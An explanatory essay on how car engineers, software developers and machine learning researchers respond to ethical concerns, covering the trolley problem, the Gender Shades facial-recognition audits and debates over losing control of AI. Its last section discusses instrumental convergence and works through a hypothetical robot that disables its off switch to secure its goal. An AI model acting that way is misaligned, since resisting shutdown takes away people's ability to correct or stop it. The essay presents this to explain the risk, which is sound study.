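# How engineering communities have received ethical questions about the systems they build

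## Three engineering communities and four ways to answer an ethical question

Engineering ethics deals with the duties of people who design, build and test technical systems. American engineering societies adopted the first formal codes in 1912–1914, according to University of Hawaii course notes that draw on an introduction to software ethics by Shannon Vallor and Arvind Narayanan. A code sets out what engineers ought to do, but how practitioners respond when someone objects that a system may do harm is a separate, empirical question. Practitioners here are the people who design, build, test or research a system, as opposed to its users, regulators or outside critics. Some practitioners deny that there is a problem, some hold the product's users responsible, some look for a way to measure the problem, and a few give up money or a job over it.

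Much of the evidence comes from car engineers, software developers, and researchers in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. These three communities work under quite different pressures.

### What shapes the answers

Car engineers usually have a degree in mechanical or electrical engineering and work for a manufacturer or one of its suppliers. Most need no professional licence, because most US states exempt manufacturers' employees. *Perspectives of Engineers on Ethical Dilemmas in the Workplace* (Bielefeldt and Canney, 2016) notes that licensed engineers in the US can lose their licence for ethical violations, but that a significant share of engineers never get one. Car engineers are instead held to account through the product. An injured person can sue the manufacturer over a defective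 design. In the European Union, a public authority must approve a vehicle type before it can be sold. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own compliance with federal standards, and the road safety regulator can force a recall afterwards. A crash also has a date, a place and a victim, so the harm is hard to overlook even when its cause takes years to establish.

Nobody needs a degree or a licence to write software that millions of people use. In the University of Hawaii notes, Vallor and Narayanan contrast civil engineering projects, which take years and pass through several layers of oversight, with web companies where a single engineer may write a feature and release it directly to users. Short release cycles have weakened review by managers and lawyers, and ended it in some firms. Scale makes this worse, since engineers may know little about the people they affect. An error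 in Google Maps once led Nicaragua to send forces to its border with Costa Rica. Vendors commonly disclaim liability in their licence terms. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes software subject to the no-fault liability that already applies to physical goods, but the profession developed without it. Regulators oversee software mainly when it is part of another product, such as an aircraft or a medical device. Harm is also often invisible at first. For example, a company may learn of a data theft months after it happened.

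Machine learning overlaps with software, but it is also a research field where people build their reputations through graduate study and conference papers. Its practitioners don't need a licence either, and laws written for AI are recent and patchy. The buyer of a model is often another developer who builds it into a product, which puts an extra step between the people who trained the model and anyone it harms. Some of the harm is visible only in statistics, so a woman whose photograph a program misreads can't tell from her own case that its errors fall mostly on people who look like her.

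Other harms that worry people in this field are largely in the future. Some staff at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. Much of that work responds to the possibility of loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Car engineers can inspect a wreck, but researchers worried about loss of control have to argue from theory, laboratory experiments and smaller incidents, which leaves their colleagues far more room to disagree.

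Practitioners also differ in how often they notice an ethical question. Bielefeldt and Canney describe an unpublished survey of 222 engineering graduates, three to five years out of university, in which 45% said they rarely faced ethical or moral decisions at work and 15% said they faced them daily. Electrical and computer engineers reported the fewest such decisions, and civil and chemical engineers the most, though the differences were weak.

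### Questions about conduct and questions about the technology

Ethical questions in engineering come at two levels. The first, microethics, concerns an engineer's own conduct, such as falsifying a test record, taking a gift from a supplier, or hiding a result. One former environmental consultant told Bielefeldt and Canney that a project manager had asked him to bury findings in running text instead of presenting them in a clear table, because the manager thought staff at the US environmental regulator were too lazy to read the text. There was little doubt about what honesty required of the consultant, but the consequences for him were uncertain. He later left engineering to become a family therapist.

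Macroethics concerns the effects of engineering on society, including whether a technology should exist, who should have it and under what limits. An engineer can keep honest records, refuse every gift and still build a surveillance system that nobody should have built. Professional training prepares engineers poorly for macroethical questions because, as Bielefeldt and Canney observe, most assessments of engineering students' ethics focus on conduct. An engineer who mistakes a macroethical question for an accusation of misconduct may truthfully reply that the team is careful and honest, without answering the question.

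### Four responses and four tests

Dismissal means denying that a concern is real, relevant or worth attention now. Shifting responsibility means granting that the concern is real but holding that someone else, such as the driver, the customer or the legislature, must deal with it. Technical reframing means replacing the ethical question with a measurable engineering problem. Taking a concern on means accepting it as one's own and acting on it at some sacrifice of money, time, capability or career.

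| Response | Do the builders grant that the concern is real? | Do they accept it as theirs? | Do they turn it into something measured? | Do they change what they build, at a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | No | No | No | No |
| Shifting responsibility | Yes | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Technical reframing | Yes, at least the measurable part | Yes, in its measured form | Yes | Sometimes |
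| Taking a concern on | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |

Answers often fit more than one row. A company can restate a complaint about fairness as an error rate, spend heavily on lowering it, and in the same announcement remind customers that they alone decide how to use the product. Answers also change over time, so the labels describe individual replies better than they describe companies or people.

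Reasoned disagreement should be distinguished from dismissal, because some concerns are mistaken and engineers are sometimes the people best placed to see it. Both reject the concern, but someone who disagrees with reasons makes claims that evidence could settle, and accepts that the concern would need an answer if the evidence went the other way. Someone who dismisses a concern does neither, and just calls it silly, a matter for philosophers, or a distraction from real work. The distinction doesn't depend on who turns out to be right, since a dismissal can be correct by luck.

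### A worked example: the Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess from a photograph whether a face is male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing sets of test photographs, so the researchers assembled their own set, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split in the middle into "lighter" and "darker".

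The programs were between 87.9% and 93.7% accurate overall, but they were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. IBM's program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs from the African parliaments could have explained some of this, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African photographs, which were of good and consistent quality and covered a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women.

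Joy Buolamwini sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and Face++ in December 2017. MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, a page of questions and answers about the project, includes the replies from IBM and Microsoft. IBM wrote that it had spent nine months on a more accurate service with different training data. Microsoft called fairness "a critical issue for the industry" and said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy. Face++ had not answered by early February 2018. Corbett and Vanian (2018) reported in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology* that Microsoft announced significant improvements that June.

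IBM and Microsoft thus accepted the concern as valid and as their responsibility, but treated it as a matter of accuracy. Their replies are therefore technical reframing, though backed by some engineering work. Their choice of measure was understandable, since the audit itself had expressed the concern as an error rate. But Buolamwini also wrote on the MIT Media Lab page that authoritarian governments and others could abuse even flawless facial analysis, a problem that a lower error rate does not address. Fixing the accuracy gaps could also cause harm. To address them, IBM built a new dataset from photographs on the sharing site Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

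In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini ran the test again, adding Amazon and a small company called Kairos. None of the companies had been given the photographs. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
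| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |

All three companies in the original audit had improved, including the one that never replied. Public naming may have been the cause, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their improvement can't be compared with that of the three named companies.

Amazon, by contrast, called the new results misleading. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud division, AWS, argued that Amazon's Rekognition product had two separate functions: facial analysis, which guesses attributes such as sex, and facial recognition, which matches one face to another. He said the researchers had tested facial analysis, while police used facial recognition. He also said they had tested an outdated version and had not stated the confidence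 level they required before counting an answer, whereas Amazon advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence. He added that Amazon had run its own test on more than 12,000 images and found no significant difference in accuracy between ethnic groups.

Evidence can settle these claims, and some were good. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, also complained about confusing analysis with recognition in its *Note to Press* (2019). Confidence thresholds matter a great deal too. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers above 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini found about 17% without that filter. Amazon's internal test is weaker support because Wood reported its results by ethnicity. Skin type varies widely within an ethnic group, which is why Buolamwini and Gebru had sorted faces by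 skin type.

About two dozen AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientist at Amazon, answered Wood in an open letter later in 2019. According to VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition*, they said many specialists consider the two functions closely related, so bias in one is cause for concern about the other, and they asked Amazon to stop selling the product to police. A US government study of 189 algorithms that year supported the general concern. In one-to-one matching, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The study did not establish whether Rekognition had this bias, and Amazon had said outsiders could not download Rekognition for testing.

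Most of Amazon's reply is therefore reasoned disagreement. But its advice to police about thresholds shifts responsibility to the user, and Wood's closing reference to "anxieties over new technology" is closer to dismissal.

In June 2020, during the protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd, all three American companies made announcements about facial recognition within days of each other. IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, which Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* described as a reversal of its long defence of such use. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not been selling the technology to police and would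 not do so until there was a national law, according to Michigan Public (2020).

The companies differed in how much they gave up. IBM gave up a product line. Amazon gave up a set of customers for a limited time without conceding that the research had been right, so it changed its behaviour while still contesting part of the concern. Microsoft, by Smith's account, was already not making the sales in question, and it promised to continue that practice.

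Police have continued to use facial recognition, and the errors have continued too. McConvey (2026) reported on cases in Florida in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. In November 2026, British inspectors found that the algorithm they examined still wrongly flagged ethnic minorities more often, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The government had promised an independent watchdog days earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

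### What counts as evidence

Surveys reach the most people, but they record only what respondents notice and are willing to report. Bielefeldt and Canney surveyed 504 engineers about 719 jobs. In 31% of the jobs, the engineer had never felt confronted with an ethical dilemma about the effects of the work, and in 2%, such a dilemma was the main reason for leaving. Bielefeldt and Canney acknowledge that engineers in the 31% may have faced no dilemma or may have failed to recognise one. The sample also leaned towards people interested in the subject. Several groups came from engineering service programmes, and response rates ranged from 42% in one group of graduates to 8% among professional members of Engineers Without Borders.

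Interviews bring out reasons that a questionnaire misses, such as the consultant's account of the buried findings. But the interviews are few (he was one of 19 people, all from service programmes). People also tend to describe their own careers in a way that makes sense of how they ended.

Documents record what someone said and when, but companies write public statements like IBM's and Amazon's with customers, journalists and possible litigants in mind. Internal emails and test records are more candid. However, they tend to become public through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries, so they disproportionately cover cases that went badly.

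Behaviour is the best evidence of uptake, the degree to which a concern changes what a community builds, tests or releases, but it is poor evidence of motive. When IBM released its improved model in 2018, the company had used it to address Buolamwini's questions directly, yet Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of its Watson AI system, said that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper"; MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* quotes him as saying that the work had begun eight or nine months earlier. IBM's motives for leaving the facial recognition business in 2020 are no clearer. Rivero (2020), in *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program*, traced the exit partly to Gender Shades and partly to the protests, while IBM gave no explanation for the timing, according to MyJoyOnline's *IBM exits facial recognition business,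 calls for police reform*.

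## Dismissing the question: driverless-car engineers and the trolley problem

The trolley problem is a thought experiment about killing one person to save several. The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced it in 1967. In her version, the driver of a runaway trolley can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think the driver may change tracks. Foot compared the driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Most people think the surgeon must not do this, although the numbers are the same. In later versions, a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley or push a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the switch but not pushing the man, and philosophers still disagree about why.

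Human drivers usually react in a crash without planning, but people write a driverless car's software beforehand, so the trolley problem looked like a real design question. In a trolley case for cars, as Keeling (2019) describes it in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, the car has two options, the outcome of each is known in advance, and neither satisfies the interests of everyone affected. In an example from Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, the car can kill five pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. According to Basl and Behrends in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, questions like this came to dominate public and academic discussion of driverless-car ethics.

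In the Moral Machine, an online game designed by MIT researchers, members of the public chose whom a driverless car should spare in such dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) reports 40 million decisions, in ten languages, from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, many people over few, and the young over the old, according to Robohub's *How should autonomous vehicles be programmed*. Most players also favoured law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers, MIT News reported. The countries fell into three clusters, and the preference for the young was weaker in the "eastern" one, which included many Asian countries.

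Many people who build robots and driverless cars thought the trolley problem was irrelevant. They argued that such cases would not happen, that the car should simply brake, that its sensors could not tell who was who, and that the debate distracted from ordinary safety.

### Would it ever happen?

In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks asked readers how often they had been forced to choose which group of people to drive into. He called the dilemma "a made up question that will have no practical impact". Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* reports that Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said in August 2016 that the company's cars had driven millions of automated miles without encountering such a case. He said that encountering one would usually mean "you made a mistake a couple of seconds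 earlier".

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has put the objection more rigorously. He argues that a car going slowly enough to choose whom to hit can probably avoid hitting anyone, and that a car going too fast to avoid a crash probably lacks the control to choose. Defenders of trolley cases usually answer with a counterexample. An oncoming bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge.

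Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that trolley cases will never occur, but denies that this makes them irrelevant. The ideal gas law describes a gas whose particles take up no space and collide without losing energy. No real gas is like this, yet the law predicts the behaviour of real gases fairly well. Trolley cases are supposed to work the same way, by leaving out everything except the features whose moral importance is in doubt.

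Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake and let him hit the crowd, killing people, or accelerate into him, killing him but saving the crowd. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him. Keeling thinks that is too much to demand, and concludes that it matters whether a car does harm or merely allows it. The example can count against a rule of minimising harm even if no car ever faces this situation.

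The industry does not expect crashes to disappear. Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said the company talks about "when" fatal crashes will happen, not "whether", according to Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025). Her remark doesn't contradict Chatham, because a fatal crash need not involve a choice between victims. Chatham's record of millions of miles is decent evidence that clear-cut dilemmas are rare.

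### Brakes and sensors

When asked what the car should do, Chatham said the answer was almost always "slam on the brakes", because the car detects what is directly ahead with the most certainty and can brake more precisely than it can swerve. He allowed that an extreme enough situation might call for something else.

This is hard to fault as engineering advice, but it doesn't remove the moral question. A car that always brakes in its own lane leaves the harm with whoever is already in its path, which is roughly what Keeling recommends for the motorcyclist, on moral grounds. Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, accepts the industry's point that manufacturers are programming cars to be safe, not to solve trolley problems. But he says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that it is also fair to ask, "What would the car do in these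 situations?" The car will do something, whether its designers planned it or it follows from their other rules.

Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, raised the objection about sensors. The Daily Herald's *Google's chief of self-driving cars downplays 'the trolley problem'* reports that he called it "a fun problem for philosophers to think about" and said that a car could not judge one person's worth against another's, "convict versus nun". Brooks made the same objection, using nuns and robbers as his example, and pointed out that a robber could dress as a nun.

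Real cars are also unsure what will happen next. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argue that reasoning about risks is a different kind of thing from reasoning about known outcomes, so answers to trolley cases won't carry over. Keeling replies with the standard theory of decisions under risk. For each action, the car considers every way the world might turn out, multiplies the probability of each by the moral value of the outcome, and adds up the results:

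expected value of an action = Σ (probability of each possible world × value of the outcome in that world)

The car then takes the action with the highest total. Trolley cases cannot help with the probabilities, but Keeling argues that they help settle the values.

In an invented example, a car estimates a 2% chance that a pedestrian at the kerb will step out. Braking hard is certain to jolt the passengers, which the car's designers score as a harm of 1. If they score hitting the pedestrian at 100, driving on has an expected harm of 2, so the car should brake. If they score it at 40, the expected harm is 0.8, so the car should drive on. Better sensors would improve the 2% estimate, but the designers would still have to choose between 100 and 40.

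Keeling concedes that trolley cases should not be used to control a car directly. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the actions the car may perform. Derek Leben's algorithm, for example, compares everyone's chances of survival under each action and picks the action that gives the worst-placed person the best chance. But a real car may not know how many people are involved, let alone their chances. Such algorithms also need explicit rules, whereas driving software often relies on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Keeling calls this objection decisive, but he thinks trolley cases should inform the people who design the car.

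### Does the debate distract from safety?

Brooks wrote that what mattered was making the cars as safe as possible, which depended on handling the many unusual things a car might see. Stephen Zoepf, who directed Stanford's automotive research centre, said the trolley debate was "not productive". He thought it more important to ask how much risk from driverless cars society would accept, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholars, researchers discuss key ethical questions self-driving cars present*. Julian de Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez wrote that improvements in safety were "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas".

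Keeling agrees with that last claim, but says that objecting to trolley cases on this ground is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver. Trolley cases are meant to test claims, such as that avoiding harm is all that matters, not to help a car avoid crashes. This answers the charge that trolley cases are useless, but not Zoepf's complaint about priorities, since a legitimate question can still get far more attention than it deserves.

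### The philosophical case for the engineers

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, supports the engineers by describing how a driverless car makes decisions. She expects most cars to use something like a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for acting on incomplete information. Because the car never has complete information about the road, it assigns probabilities to the possible states of the road, takes an action, updates the probabilities based on what it observes, and repeats the process. Its designers give it a reward function, which scores results, and it searches for the course of action that will earn the most reward over time. It does not choose whom to harm at a single moment when the outcomes are known.

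Engineers also could not easily teach such a car to handle trolley cases. A learning system needs many examples, including failures. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times, but they could not do that with cars and pedestrians. Simulation avoids the injuries, but somebody still has to tell the system which answer is correct, and philosophers don't agree on one. Roff argues that surveys don't solve this either, because they reveal only what people think, and people in experiments often choose inconsistently under uncertainty.

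But her conclusion is quite different from Brooks's. She thinks the trolley problem hides the real moral decisions, which engineers make when they choose what the car should optimise and how it should trade one goal against another. She also asks who will benefit, since driverless delivery may serve affluent shoppers well and do nothing for poor neighbourhoods without a supermarket. Keeling and Roff agree that choosing the car's goals is a moral matter, but disagree about whether trolley cases help designers choose them.

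The trolley problem's history offers another reason to doubt that they do. The problem can be read as a paradox. Most people think that diverting the trolley is permissible and that pushing the man off the bridge is not, yet it is hard to see a morally important difference between these two ways of killing one person to save five. One of these beliefs must be wrong. Optimists hope to find a principle that justifies the different reactions, but after half a century none has won general agreement. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people think it is permissible to use a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor, although his body stops the trolley just as it would if someone had pushed him.

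Keeling's own example of a useful principle, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, forbids killing someone merely as a means of saving others. It would rule out both the push and the trapdoor, so it does not account well for people's reactions to these cases. Those reactions may not reflect anything morally important. If they don't, people's reactions to very similar cases about cars are suspect too. More realistic cases might produce more reliable reactions, but making cases more realistic mostly means adding risk, which people are notoriously bad at judging.

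This is a strong reason not to take a car's values from the Moral Machine. It also weakens Keeling's argument about the motorcyclist, which rests on a reaction to a single case. But designers would still have to choose the car's values, using more general principles, such as that people who travel by car should not push the risks onto pedestrians and cyclists.

### What companies wrote and what experts said

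Brooks, Chatham and Urmson are only three people, but *Ethical issues in focus by the autonomous vehicles industry* (Martinho, Herber and colleagues, 2021) covers 29 companies that held permits to test driverless cars in California. It compares 86 of their business and technical reports with 238 scholarly articles. The researchers read the reports for 21 ethical issues and checked the results with a keyword search. More than half of the articles referred to the trolley problem, but the researchers found no trolley case in the company reports.

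The reports did discuss crashes. Toyota wrote that no automated system was likely to prevent them entirely. Companies called the rare and dangerous situations "edge cases" and proposed to handle them by using simulation and radar and by slowing down where the view was blocked. Nuro, which makes delivery vehicles that carry no people, came closest to discussing a moral dilemma. It wrote that in an unavoidable collision its vehicle could put the safety of people ahead of its cargo.

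This silence does not prove that the companies dismissed the question. They wrote these documents for investors, customers and regulators, and may have had legal reasons to avoid the subject. A manufacturer that programs a car to swerve and kill one person instead of several could face punitive damages for deliberately targeting that person, while letting the car continue might cost it less in court. Martinho and colleagues think this account oversimplifies the law, but it shows why a company might worry about the question and say nothing. The silence also makes it unlikely that the trolley debate distracted these companies much from safety. It is more troubling that none of the reports addressed fairness, because any way of distributing risk on the road raises that issue, even without a trolley case.

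In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts about two trolley-style dilemmas. Of these experts, 33 had helped develop driverless cars, 10 had experience in AI, automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators. In one dilemma, a car rounds a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of the car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each answer, the interviewers changed the details, for example by adding people, changing someone's age, or putting a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

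| Response when the details changed | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their view on both dilemmas | 8 |
| Changed their view on the two pedestrians only | 6 |
| Changed their view on the boulder only | 2 |
| Wavered without settling on a new view | 11 |
| Kept their view on both | 13 |
| Gave evasive answers | 6 |

Seventeen experts cited saving more lives, ten cited the rules of the road, and ten cited who was responsible for the danger. Three insisted on always protecting the car's occupant. Five were willing to consider people's character, and one of them wanted to know how valuable each person was to society, the judgement that Urmson had said a car could not make.

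Most of these experts were evidently able to take the question seriously. Their answers tell us less about how they behave at work, because they had agreed to an interview about ethics and the interviewers pressed them for answers. The figures also don't show how common each view is in the industry, since the researchers recruited partly through other participants, most participants worked in Western countries, and the follow-up questions varied from person to person. The "evasive" label is also debatable. One of the six said that the car "does not only have these two options" and should distribute risk according to several principles, which is a substantive answer that researchers have since tried to implement.

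### From trolleys to risk

In 2017 a German ethics commission issued 20 principles for automated driving, the first government guidelines on the subject. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), they put human life above property and forbid crash software from considering people's personal attributes. A car that follows them therefore doesn't need to distinguish nuns from robbers. Milford and colleagues understand the principles to reject sacrificing innocent people to save others, though some scholars think they still allow risk to be calculated.

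The ban on choosing victims by personal attributes conflicts with the preferences of the Moral Machine's players, who wanted to spare the young. The experiment's designers accept that policy need not follow public preferences, but say it would be hard to explain to the public why children get no special protection. Himmelreich argues that people disagree too deeply about morality for philosophers to settle the matter, so a car's values should come from a social compromise. Keeling replies that public acceptance is necessary but not sufficient, because a majority can favour an immoral rule. The German commission took much the same position when it ruled out choosing victims by age.

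Gerdes, working with Ford, looked for an answer in traffic law and the court decisions that interpret it. He describes these as a social contract in which every driver owes other road users a duty of care. Under his proposal, a driverless car obeys the traffic code unless it must break the code to avoid a collision, and it never compares the number or value of the lives at stake. If a cyclist runs a red light in front of it, the car still owes the cyclist a duty of care and must do everything physically possible to avoid a crash, but it may not swerve into someone who was obeying the law.

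Streetsblog USA overstates the case when it objects that this would justify a car in running the cyclist down, since Gerdes requires the car to try everything short of endangering others. But the article notes that nearly a dozen US states let cyclists treat a red light as something like a stop sign. The same cyclist could therefore be at fault in one state and not in the next, which makes fault an awkward basis for deciding who bears the danger. The article adds that a protected cycle lane would prevent the conflict, a solution open to city planners but not to the people programming the car.

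Other engineers have built the ethics into motion planning, the software that chooses a car's path. A planner can estimate the risk that each possible path imposes on each road user and compare the paths. For example, a car might be overtaking a cyclist on a narrow road (the numbers here are again invented). If it passes close by, the risk is 5 for the cyclist and 1 for the car's occupants. If it moves out towards oncoming traffic, the risk is 3.5 for each. A planner that minimises total risk will pass close by, because 6 is less than 7. A planner that protects whoever is in most danger will move out. This second planner resembles Leben's algorithm but uses estimates instead of certainties.

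*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) describes an earlier planner that weighs risk by four ethical principles to share it fairly. It adds that risk can look different from different vehicles. Cutting in front of a slower car may be objectively safe but still frighten the people inside it. The paper therefore proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all the road users involved.

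### How much of the reaction was dismissal

Chatham gave reasons for disagreeing. He cited a driving record, explained why braking works better than swerving, and allowed for exceptions. Urmson was right about what the sensors could do, but he answered more of the question than he admitted when he said that Google's system worked hardest to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then things that don't move. That ranking is a sensible moral judgement about whom to protect. Milford and colleagues also cite a 2014 Google patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Urmson for a car that positions itself within its lane to reduce its own risk, which could mean moving closer to someone else. Urmson was starting to reframe the problem as a technical one when he said he preferred to put it in "a frame that we can actually do something with".

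Brooks came closest to dismissing the question. He mocked the people who discussed the dilemma, called it irrelevant, and said there was nothing sensible to say for now about whether machines would be moral. Yet most of his essay is about ethical problems he thought others had missed. He worried that driverless cars would not understand the small signals drivers and pedestrians use to give way to one another, and that owners would leave empty cars circling the block to avoid looking for a parking space.

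The engineers were thus largely right to reject a choice between identifiable victims with known fates. But they were wrong whenever they suggested that no moral decisions remained, because their designs already determined who would bear more of the risk. Some colleagues saw this early. Gerdes held a workshop on driverless ethics for 90 engineers and researchers, including some from Tesla and Google, according to HeraldNet's *What are the 'ethics' of self-driving cars?*. By 2023 he could report that Ford was using his work on the duty of care to write requirements for its automated vehicles, as rules about following distance and reasonable speed.

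## Dismissal or disagreement: machine learning researchers and the risk of losing control of AI

Researchers who doubt that people will lose control of AI have had no track record to cite, unlike Andrew Chatham, who could support his doubts about trolley cases with millions of miles of automated driving. They have lacked one because, for most of the debate, nobody had built a system capable enough to test the question. The debate grew after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far more capable than people could pursue goals its makers never intended and resist correction.

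Many machine learning researchers disagreed. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned common objections from 42 interviews with researchers into survey statements. The 111 respondents, mostly academics, rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

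| Statement | Agreed | Average, academics | Average, industry | Average, safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
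| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

The safety researchers' averages come from ten people at most. Among respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both. These views look opposed, but the respondents may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI. A researcher who accepts one objection has not necessarily dismissed the whole subject.

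### "Too far off"

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison has two premises, that dangerous AI is a long way off and that nobody can do useful work on the problem until it is closer. The field's history made both attractive. Funding had collapsed more than once, in periods known as AI winters, after researchers promised too much, and many academics had learned to distrust grand predictions.

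Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, disputed the second premise. If astronomers saw an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in fifty years, he argued, nobody would say it was too soon to worry, because the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes and how distant the danger is. He also thought a fairer comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without working out what they would breathe, since companies were already spending billions on general AI.

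The first premise has weakened considerably since then. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast made a year earlier. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the idea of AI systems designing better AI systems was abstract and futuristic until recently, but that AI companies are now starting to pursue it.

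Some experts still have long timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a panel polled in April and May 2026 about when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expected this in 2050, assuming it happens this century.

People could lose control of AI well before it masters every occupation. AI that can do AI research might be enough, because each system could help build a stronger successor faster than people could check it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers looked for people through papers and workshops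 on self-improving AI, recommendations and professional contacts, so the 25 were not a cross-section of the field. They also sought out critics, but their search was unlikely to reach researchers who find the whole topic silly.

The first premise of Ng's joke was a forecast, though the joke sounds like dismissal. Evidence could overturn that forecast and has already weakened it.

### No drive to dominate

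Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, accepts that machines will eventually surpass people. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that this need not make the machines dangerous, because intelligence alone does not produce a desire to dominate. In their view, humans and other social animals compete for dominance because evolution rewarded it. AI systems have no such history, so they would have that desire only if engineers built it in.

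Russell answered that a machine can do harm without any drive to dominate. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off because, as he put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for the tendency of systems with very different goals to adopt the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation, because these help achieve almost any goal.

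For example, suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch, it is sure to deliver the coffee but loses 0.01 for the effort, so its expected score is 0.99. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even though the calculation includes no fear or ambition.

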